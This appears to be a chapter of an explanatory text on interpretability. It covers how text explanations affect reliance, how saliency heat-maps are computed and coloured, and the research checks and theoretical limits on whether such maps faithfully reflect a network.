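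Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging whether answers were correct when the wording of the explanation reflected how confident the model was.

Stating uncertainty can also reduce over-reliance. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Expressions of uncertainty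 help only if they appear where the model is more likely to be wrong, because doubt about a correct answer can lead to under-reliance.

### What sentences can express

Despite these risks, sentences can carry information that a heat-map cannot. A heat-map colours each part of an input, which can show where something mattered but not how two parts were related. A sentence can state that missed payments count more for people who have recently changed jobs. It can also state an absence, such as "The X-ray shows no fluid around the lungs." A heat-map might colour the area, but it would not show that the lack of fluid mattered.

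Stating that a factor played no role can also have drawbacks. When Van den Bulck and colleagues gave language models the race and gender of rejected law-school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added that these had played no role. The statement was correct, but it appeared in 38% of the texts for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those that included the statement covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

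Readers can also ask questions about a text explanation. Truss and colleagues mention TalkToModel, a system that lets people question a machine-learning model in conversation. How reliable the replies are depends on how the system produces them. If the refused applicant asks what would have happened with two missed payments, a system that runs the lender's model will answer correctly that the lender would have accepted the application. A language model that only continues the conversation could give a wrong answer just as fluently.

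## Making a heat-map

A heat-map can mark dozens of places in a photograph at once, which would take a long paragraph to describe. However, maps that look alike can come from very different numbers. Suppose a nature reserve uses a neural network to identify animals in photographs from its trail cameras. Three heat-maps of the same photograph might all have a red patch over a fox's head:

| Picture | What the colours stand for | What it leaves open |
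|---|---|---|
| Activation map | How strongly part of the network responded to each place | Whether the response affected the output |
| Attribution map | How much each place moved the output, according to some method | Why the place mattered |
| Attention map | How much weight the network gave each place at one step | What the network did with the information |

### Activity is not influence

Many image networks are convolutional: they use small filters to scan the picture for patterns. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations with one number for each region of the picture. If a filter responds to wire fencing, its feature map will have high values along a fence, even if the fence has no effect on whether the network outputs "fox" or "badger".

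A network combines many feature maps, so the most active one may have little influence on the answer. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) compared the most active feature map for a photograph with a separate measurement of which parts of the photograph the output depended on. For one photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. For a different photograph, the most active map responded to people's faces, but the output depended on a dog.

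Attention weights are also easy to mistake for influence. A network with an attention mechanism calculates a weight for each word or image region, and the weight determines how much information the network takes from it at that step. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether these weights explain the output of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. One network correctly judged a film review to be negative, and its attention map highlighted the word "waste", a plausible reason. But they found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave practically the same output. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

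They also checked whether the output was most sensitive to the words with the most attention. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately before applying attention. The difference is likely because a word in a recurrent network can also affect the output through the network's memory, which an attention map leaves out (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*).

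These experiments used older networks, but the general caution still applies. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that attention is at best a partial attribution. Some newer methods build attributions from attention weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes one that multiplies each weight by a measure of how sensitive the output is to that weight. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes another, which learns to combine a language model's many sets of attention weights to predict the effect of removing part of the text. Its attributions were about as good as those from methods that need much more computation.

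### Gradients

The simplest attribution methods start from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one input changes. In the lender's formula, the gradient is 3 for missed payments and −2 for years in the job. Multiplying these by the applicant's four missed payments and two years gives +12 and −4, the two bars in the lender's chart.

An image network is much more complicated than the lender's formula, but for very small changes to a given picture it behaves almost like a weighted sum. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make saliency maps in three steps:

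1. Choose an answer, such as "fox", and take the network's score for it.
2. Calculate the gradient of that score for the red, green and blue values of every pixel.
3. Ignore the plus and minus signs, and colour each pixel by the largest of its three gradients.

The method is quick because one backward pass through the network gives all the gradients. However, it shows only what a tiny change would do. Suppose a network's output rises with an input x until it reaches 1 and then stays there, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2, a small change in x does not change the output, so the gradient is 0. A gradient map would leave this input uncoloured, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

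Sundararajan and colleagues solved this problem with integrated gradients. Their method compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, and averages the gradient over all the points in between:

```
attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient from baseline to input
```

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient of min(x, 1) is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the rise in the output, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. When a function has many inputs, their attributions always add up to the difference between its output for those inputs and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

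Software estimates the average by calculating the gradient at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points, from 0.4 to 2, would give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 points would give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly the right total and using more points if they don't.

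The choice of baseline affects the attribution, as it did for the lender's bars. If the baseline for min(x, 1) were 1 instead of 0, the attribution would be 0, because the output is 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black picture as the baseline. But a black pixel in the photograph then matches the baseline, so its attribution is always zero. The map could never highlight the fox's black legs, even if the network relied on them. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. They cite research in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most attributions.

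SHAP is commonly used for tables of facts, such as loan applications, and one version efficiently calculates exact values for models made of decision trees. When the facts are closely related, such as a customer's age and how long they have had an account, the results can depend heavily on how SHAP fills in the facts it leaves out.

Two methods can also divide the credit differently even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline sets both to 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it stays the smaller one as both rise together from the baseline. SHAP changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders. Whichever input changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over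 the other is somewhat subjective.

### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion makes a heat-map without using gradients. The software covers part of the photograph with a grey square, runs the network again and records how much the score falls. It then moves the square and repeats this across the whole picture. If the network's probability for "fox" is 90% for the original photograph, 30% with the head covered and 88% with the fence covered, the head gets a value of 60 and the fence gets 2.

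The results are easy to explain because each number comes from an actual change to the picture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the researchers slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball".

Occlusion is slow, because a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time needs 169 positions to cover a picture 224 pixels wide and high. A larger square would be faster but would make the map coarser. The method can also miss features that can substitute for each other. If either of the fox's ears is enough for the network to recognise it, covering one ear at a time changes nothing and both stay uncoloured. Sarpong and Commey also warn that altered pictures may be unlike any in the network's training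 data. The score might then fall because of the grey square itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, combines activations with gradients. It usually uses the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to things like parts of objects but still preserve their rough location. The calculation has two steps:

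```
weight of a feature map = average gradient of the score over the map's cells
heat-map = ReLU(sum of each feature map × its weight)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A real layer may have hundreds of feature maps, but two small ones are enough to show how the method works. Suppose that increasing the first map's activations would raise the score for "fox", giving it a weight of 0.5, while increasing the second's would lower the score, giving it a weight of −0.2:

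```
First map         Second map        Weighted sum        Heat-map
 1   0             0   3             0.5  −0.6           0.5   0
 0   2             1   0            −0.2   1.0           0     1.0
```

The weighted sum for the top-right cell, for example, is 0.5 × 0 + (−0.2) × 3 = −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The cell has the highest activation, 3, so it would be the brightest spot on a map of activations, but it is blank in the Grad-CAM heat-map because that activation counted against "fox".

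Grad-CAM is good at producing different maps for different answers. When Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each animal covered only that animal. Some methods that colour individual pixels produced almost identical maps for the two.

The drawback is low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer had a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224. A map this coarse can show that the fox's head mattered, but not whether the ears or the eyes did. Some earlier layers have finer grids, but they found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing between answers.

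### From numbers to colours

These methods all produce numbers. Someone, often the programmer who wrote the software's default settings, has to decide how to turn those numbers into colours.

A 14-by-14 grid has to be enlarged to fit the photograph. The usual technique, bilinear interpolation, fills the space between cells with intermediate values. In the centre of the small heat-map above, where the four cells meet, the enlarged picture would show their average, 0.375. The network did not produce that value, and the smooth colours make the map look more detailed than it is.

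Pixel-level methods must instead combine three attributions for each pixel, one for each colour channel. Suppose they are +3, −3 and 0. Adding them gives 0, so the pixel doesn't show on the heat-map. Ignoring the signs and keeping the largest value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 3. A common procedure in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) ignores the signs and adds the values, which gives 6.

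A heat-map can also show whether each value is positive or negative. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) displays the same attributions in two ways, without signs and with different colours for positive and negative values. Without signs, an area that lowered the score for "fox" looks the same as one that raised it. Grad-CAM removes negative values because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to locate the object and thought that negative areas probably belonged to other objects.

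Removing negative values makes sense for finding a fox, but they can be informative. Sundararajan and colleagues made a map for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the insides had negative ones, which suggested that the network focused on the boundaries. Without the negative values, the map would colour only the edges, and a doctor could not tell whether the insides had counted against the grade or had no effect.

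The next choice is the scale. Software often divides each map by its own highest value, so that the strongest colour always appears somewhere. The small heat-map's values are 0.5 and 1.0. If another photograph's values were 100 times smaller, at 0.005 and 0.01, its heat-map would look the same. A reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that both photographs contained equally strong evidence of a fox. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for the whole set of pictures.

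A few extreme pixels can also spoil a scale. If one pixel has a value of 50 and the rest are no higher than 1, the rest will fall in the lowest 2% of the scale and be almost invisible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the common remedy of giving the strongest colour to every pixel above the 99th percentile. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share that colour, however much their values differ.

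Many designers also hide low values. A threshold of 15% of the maximum would keep both coloured cells in the small heat-map, while a threshold of 60% would keep only one. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) kept only the top 1% of values in brain images and the top 5% in ordinary photographs, because these settings nearly always gave the highest scores in its tests. Stricter thresholds left too little colour to interpret.

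A method can look more precise simply because its threshold leaves less of the picture coloured. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) compared four methods and avoided this problem by colouring the same amount of each image for every method.

The last step is to combine the map with the photograph. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) illustrates several options, including a transparent overlay, a mask that hides the least important parts, and a version of the photograph that is darker where the attributions are low. An overlay helps people see which object a patch of colour covers, but the photograph's own colours can affect how strong the patch looks, so a red patch may look stronger on a red fox than on snow.

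Some methods multiply the attributions by the brightness of the pixels, which makes the map sharper. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* argues that this artificially enhances the picture. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same gradient, 0.2, but brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.18 and 0.02, so the map shows a crisp edge that comes from the photograph, even though the network is equally sensitive to both pixels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline involves the same multiplication.

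### How people see the colours

Colour scales have no fixed meaning. In one figure from Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks evidence for an answer in some panels and blue marks it in others. Sundararajan and colleagues used green for positive and red for negative on an image of a retina, but red for positive and blue for negative in a text.

Labarta and colleagues tested three colour scales with 455 people, of whom 78 reported a visual impairment, usually colour blindness. The first scale runs from blue through white to red. The second, Coolwarm, uses softer blues and reds. The third, Cividis, runs from blue to yellow and was designed for people with colour vision deficiencies. Each person saw 16 pictures with heat-maps and judged whether the AI had identified each picture correctly.

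On average, they were right 51.4% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin, but their average confidence was 73%. People with visual impairments were about as accurate as everyone else. They were less confident, however, and they rated the task as harder and their own work as less efficient. The size of these gaps varied with the colour scale:

| Colour scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
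|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A gap of 0 means no difference between the groups. A gap of 0.30 means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person without an impairment would have the better rating about 65% of the time.

Surprisingly, the gaps between people with and without impairments were larger with Cividis than with blue-white-red. This could be because Cividis was harder for people with impairments or because it was easier for everyone else. Labarta and colleagues report that the colour scale had no significant effect on accuracy, but the detailed tests they present compare the two groups of people, not the scales. Accuracy was also so close to chance that the experiment was unlikely to detect a scale that helped. The results give designers a reason to test a scale with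 colour-blind readers, even one designed for them, but they don't show which scale is best.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked whether people thought a map matched an object. They showed each of 90 people Grad-CAM maps in one of three forms: heat-maps, contour lines like those on a hiking map, or masks that revealed only the areas above a threshold. For each photograph, people saw nine versions of the same map with different settings and selected any that captured the object well.

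People used the extra detail in heat-maps and contours. They accepted more versions as the overlap between the map and the object increased, and the number rose almost twice as fast with heat-maps and contours as with masks. A heat-map can show that a patch outside the object is faint, so people can discount it, whereas a mask shows every visible area as equally important. Heat-maps and contours did about equally well, but people found contours more mentally demanding.

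People also accepted more versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object (an average of 3.6 of the nine) than when it missed part of the object (2.4). This tolerance for extra coverage may make Grad-CAM's coarse patches look more accurate than they are.

The settings also affected people's judgements. When a map covered too much, people tended to prefer versions with a higher threshold, which shrinks the coloured area. Someone who adjusts the threshold by eye can therefore make a map fit the fox better without learning anything more about the network. A map that fits the fox well may still be unfaithful, since the network may recognise foxes by the fence where they usually appear. Zhao and colleagues measured whether people thought the map fitted the object, not whether they understood the network.

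### What the caption must state

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only in relation to the assumptions behind it, and that researchers should report both. For a heat-map, the caption should state:

- which output the map explains, such as the score for "fox"
- whether the numbers are activations, attributions or attention weights, and which method produced them
- the baseline or the layer, if the method uses one
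- what each colour means, and what happened to negative values
- whether the colours are comparable with those in other pictures
- any threshold, enlargement or other processing

The nature reserve could write:

> Red areas raised the network's score for "fox", according to Grad-CAM (last convolutional layer). We enlarged a 14 × 14 grid to fit the photograph, so the edges of the red areas are approximate. Areas without colour had little effect or lowered the score. We hid values below 15% of the maximum. The deepest red marks the highest value in this photograph, so shades can't be compared between photographs.

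Rangers who only want to know why the network answered "fox" may need just the first sentence and the warning about the edges. The rest could go behind a link for engineers comparing two versions of the network.

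## Checking that a heat-map reflects the network

The nature reserve has no correct heat-map to compare with the red patch over the fox's head, however convincing the patch looks. Researchers therefore change something whose effect they can predict and check whether the map responds as expected.

| Check | What changes | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | The network's weights or training labels | The map stays the same | Whether the map marks the right places |
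| Deletion | The marked parts of the picture | The score falls no faster than with random deletions | Whether the score fell because the picture looked strange |
| Stability | The picture, in ways that leave the output alone | The map changes | Whether the stable map is faithful |
| Planted cue | The training data, so that the network has to use a known cue | The map misses the cue | Whether the method finds other kinds of cue |
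| Localisation | Nothing; an expert outlines the object | The map's strongest point is outside the outline | Whether the network used what the expert outlined |

The randomisation test comes first because it can quickly rule out a heat-map method. If a map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it cannot show what the trained network learned.

### Randomising the network

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks places where a picture's brightness changes sharply. It uses no trained network, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to check whether a saliency map reflects the trained network.

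The first test randomises the weights:

1. Make a heat-map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared its heat-maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

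Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed; its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method calculates gradients but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the picture, which makes the maps crisper. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers displayed and compared the maps. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of the network. The maps from before and after were still similar if the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The bird stayed visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the brightness of the pixels,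 so the photograph appears in the map regardless of what the network does. Removing the signs to make a map tidier may therefore remove the part that depends on the network.

Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with a single small filter to explain why edges appear so readily. The filter responds in the same way throughout an even area of the picture, so neighbouring pixels there get the same gradient. Its responses change at an edge, so the gradients change too, even if the filter's weights are random.

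### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. Many of the original tests used pictures of a single handwritten digit on an empty background. A map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network might too, because the picture contains nothing else. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the method.

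Yona and Greenfeld therefore trained a network on a different task, detecting whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. They agree that a useful map has to depend on the network, but they doubt that their version of the test can help anyone choose between methods, since both guided backpropagation and plain gradients pass it.

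Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity score to rank methods. Two maps of random noise have very little similarity, so a method that produced only noise would score very well. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may partly explain their good scores.

Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the grass cannot affect the output, whatever the layers above do, so a faithful map should leave it uncoloured before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the output barely changed, so a faithful map should have barely changed too.

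This second objection does not defend guided backpropagation in the original experiments, because its maps persisted even when no trained layers were left. But it does show why a larger change in the map is not necessarily better. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show only whether randomisation affects the map.

Researchers still sometimes conclude more from the weight-randomisation test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The researchers found that the heat-maps changed considerably when they randomised the weights, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

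### Deleting what the map marks

If the network relies on the fox's head, removing it should lower the predicted probability of "fox". *RISE* (2018) bases two measurements on this idea. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the strongest colour on the map, and records how fast the probability falls. Insertion starts without the pixels, adds them in the same order and records how fast the probability rises.

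Suppose the reserve gets these results for its fox photograph:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 90% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 41% |
| In random order | 90% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 71% |

The map's average is lower than the random row's, which means the score fell faster, so the map does better than chance. The random row is essential because deleting enough of any photograph will lower the score.

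However, the network has never seen a fox with a grey hole in place of its head. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of such unfamiliar pictures by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant colour. A network that had correctly identified 76.7% of the original pictures identified only 0.5% of the altered ones. But when they trained new networks on pictures with 90% of the pixels missing, accuracy was 63.5%. The altered pictures still contained most of the useful information, and the first network had failed because they were unfamiliar.

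Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Make a heat-map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The better the map found useful pixels, the lower the accuracy should be.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four mattered. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs and started on the four that mattered.

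They then tested maps on three large collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or deleting pixels at random, and often did worse than random deletion. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of each picture, a technique called SmoothGrad, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random deletion. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other measures how much they vary between the noisy copies.

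These results are about a new network, which may use different evidence from the original. If the reserve deletes every fox's head and retrains, the new network may learn to recognise foxes by their tails, and its accuracy would stay high even if the original had relied entirely on heads. Remove-and-retrain is therefore better for measuring whether a method finds useful information in a collection of pictures than for checking a map of one decision.

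The score may also favour certain kinds of map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A network can often fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing object, so part of the variants' advantage may come from the shape of the deleted area.

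A compromise that takes less computation is to replace each marked area with a blurred copy, which keeps its colours but removes its detail. When Binder and colleagues did this, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done poorly under randomisation. The choice of check can therefore change which method looks best.

Scores of this kind can also conflict with people's impressions. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how a network's predictions for chest X-rays changed as more of the marked area became visible. A higher score is better:

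| Order in which areas appeared | Score |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |

Grad-CAM scored worse than random, although the researchers thought its maps looked more focused and easier to explain. They advise caution about the score because of this mismatch, but it is equally a reason for caution about focused maps, which can be unfaithful to the network.

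### Shifting and nudging the picture

If a change to a picture doesn't affect the network's output, a reader might expect it not to affect the heat-map either. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this by shifting the pixel values. One network received pictures with values from 0 to 1. Another received the same pictures with values from −1 to 0, and the researchers adjusted this second network to cancel out the shift. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same outputs.

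A single unit shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies a pixel's brightness by 2 and adds a constant:

| | Original scale | Shifted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Calculation | 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 | 2 × (−0.2) + 3 = 2.6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × brightness | 1.6 | −0.4 |

The gradient stays the same, but multiplying it by the brightness gives an attribution with the opposite sign. In the experiment, gradient maps passed, while maps that multiplied gradients by brightness failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero but passed when the baseline was the darkest value on each scale.

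The zero baseline fails partly because zero means black on the original scale but white on the shifted one, so the two maps compare the picture with different images. Someone who sees only the finished map would not know this, which is another reason to state the baseline in the caption.

Kindermans and colleagues also made maps show patterns of their choice. They added a chequered pattern to every input and again adjusted the network to cancel it out. The pattern had no effect on the output, but it still appeared in the integrated gradients map, even with the black baseline.

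Guided backpropagation passed the original shift test because it uses only the weights, which were the same in both networks. It failed the randomisation test, so a method that passes one check can still fail the other.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pixel changes that people could not see but that would alter the heat-map. Their program changed a photograph in up to 300 small steps, each meant to move the heat-map further from the original, and kept only versions that received the same label. It could be set to reduce the importance the map gave to the top-ranked pixels, move the map's centre or shift the highlighting towards a chosen area. In their examples, no pixel changed by more than eight brightness levels, but the highlighting moved from the object to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant. The attacks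 worked on heat-maps made with gradients, integrated gradients and another method, DeepLIFT.

A map that moves in this way may still be faithful. The researchers explain that a neural network divides its possible inputs into many small regions, and its gradient can change abruptly from one region to the next. The gradient map may then accurately reflect a real change in the network. But the reserve cannot treat the map of one photograph as evidence about other photographs that look the same. Because the attack searches for the worst case, it does not show how often ordinary camera noise would move a map.

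### Planting a cue

The most direct check is to create a case with a known answer. The reserve could stamp a small triangle on half its training photographs and train a network to detect the triangle. It should then confirm that erasing the triangle reverses the output, because the network may have learned something else, such as a slight blur left by the stamping. After that, it can check whether the map highlights the triangle.

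Yona and Greenfeld built tasks like this. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. On the same picture, the first network's maps highlighted the shape and the second's highlighted the digit.

They also put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of objects, which included the espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. In their examples, the maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while maps for an untrained network highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both did well on this test.

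The evidence is weaker for the paired photographs because the network was only about 77% accurate, so it may not always have relied on the right object. Yona and Greenfeld also present example maps instead of a score for the whole set. Success with a separate, visible object may not carry over to a cue such as an overall colour tint, because a heat-map has no single place to mark it. Tests with readers are needed to check whether people notice the cues that a map does highlight.

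### Comparing maps with an expert's outline

In medicine, researchers often compare a map with the area where an expert sees disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with outlines drawn by radiologists, and measured how well other radiologists matched the same outlines. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on small areas and those with complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid.

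*MedicalPatchNet* uses the X-rays from this benchmark to test a network that builds its answer from separate patches of the picture. One of the paper's measures is the hit rate, the proportion of cases in which the map's strongest point is inside the expert's outline. The hit rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure the rest of the map. A map with its strongest point on a diseased spot would count as a hit even if it also had strong colour across both lungs.

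The patch-based network performed almost as well as a conventional one. Across ten conditions, it had a 90.7% chance of giving a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to one without it, compared with 90.8% for the conventional network. Developers can therefore build a network whose parts are easier to trace instead of explaining a conventional one afterwards.

Localisation tests measure how well a map agrees with an expert, not how faithfully it reflects the network. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and fail the test, while an unfaithful map that always highlighted the lungs might pass. A poor result could therefore mean either that the map is unfaithful or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image, and only the other checks can help to tell which.

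For this reason, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends combining several checks on maps made with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture thousands of times. Researchers should measure the map's overlap with expert-defined regions, run deletion, insertion or retraining tests, and compare the map with those from other methods. They should also report the number and size of the masks, because the map depends on them.

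### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are part of the network's calculation, so they depend on the network, but researchers disagree about whether they explain its output. Jain and Wallace argued that they do not, mainly because very different weights could lead to almost the same output.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this test was too easy to fail. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, while a real network must produce all its weights by one learned procedure. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give similar outputs with different attention weights. They gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. That network did better with the original weights, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered.

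The two sides also had different standards for an explanation. Jain and Wallace's result is a serious problem if an explanation must be the only one that fits the output, but Wiegreffe and Pinter think an output can have more than one valid explanation. Someone who only wants to know whether the word "waste" lowered a film review's score can avoid the dispute by deleting it and running the network again.

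### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even a perfectly calculated attribution may not answer the reader's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete, as before, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds together separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

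The reader's question is what would happen to the output if one input changed a little. Take three models with a single input x, which is currently 2, and a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x / 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at 1 − 0 = 1 for all three. But a small increase in x raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but it can't be used to predict how the output will change if x increases further.

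The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the reader is asking about.
- The model could be any of a wide variety of functions. Whatever it does inside that range, it could have many different straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.

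Under these assumptions, someone can give the attribution any value by changing the model's behaviour away from the input, while keeping its behaviour near the input fixed. No rule for interpreting the attribution can then guarantee better results than random guessing. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the input will raise the output, nor does an attribution of zero imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, treating values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

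Trained networks may be much better behaved than the functions in the proof, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, as did LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

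The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, but people usually read a heat-map in patches. The theorem also covers groups of inputs, though these experiments do not show how well real maps work for whole regions.

Attributions do reveal the effect of a change when the model is a plain weighted sum, like the lender's. For any model that has gradients, they show the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, the reliable approach is to run the model many times. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs could detect more than 90% of the cases in which a model was sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. Their calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

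*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately can fail, even for very simple functions, when the inputs are correlated and so carry overlapping information. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For a photograph, that could mean one score for the fox's head instead of thousands for its pixels.

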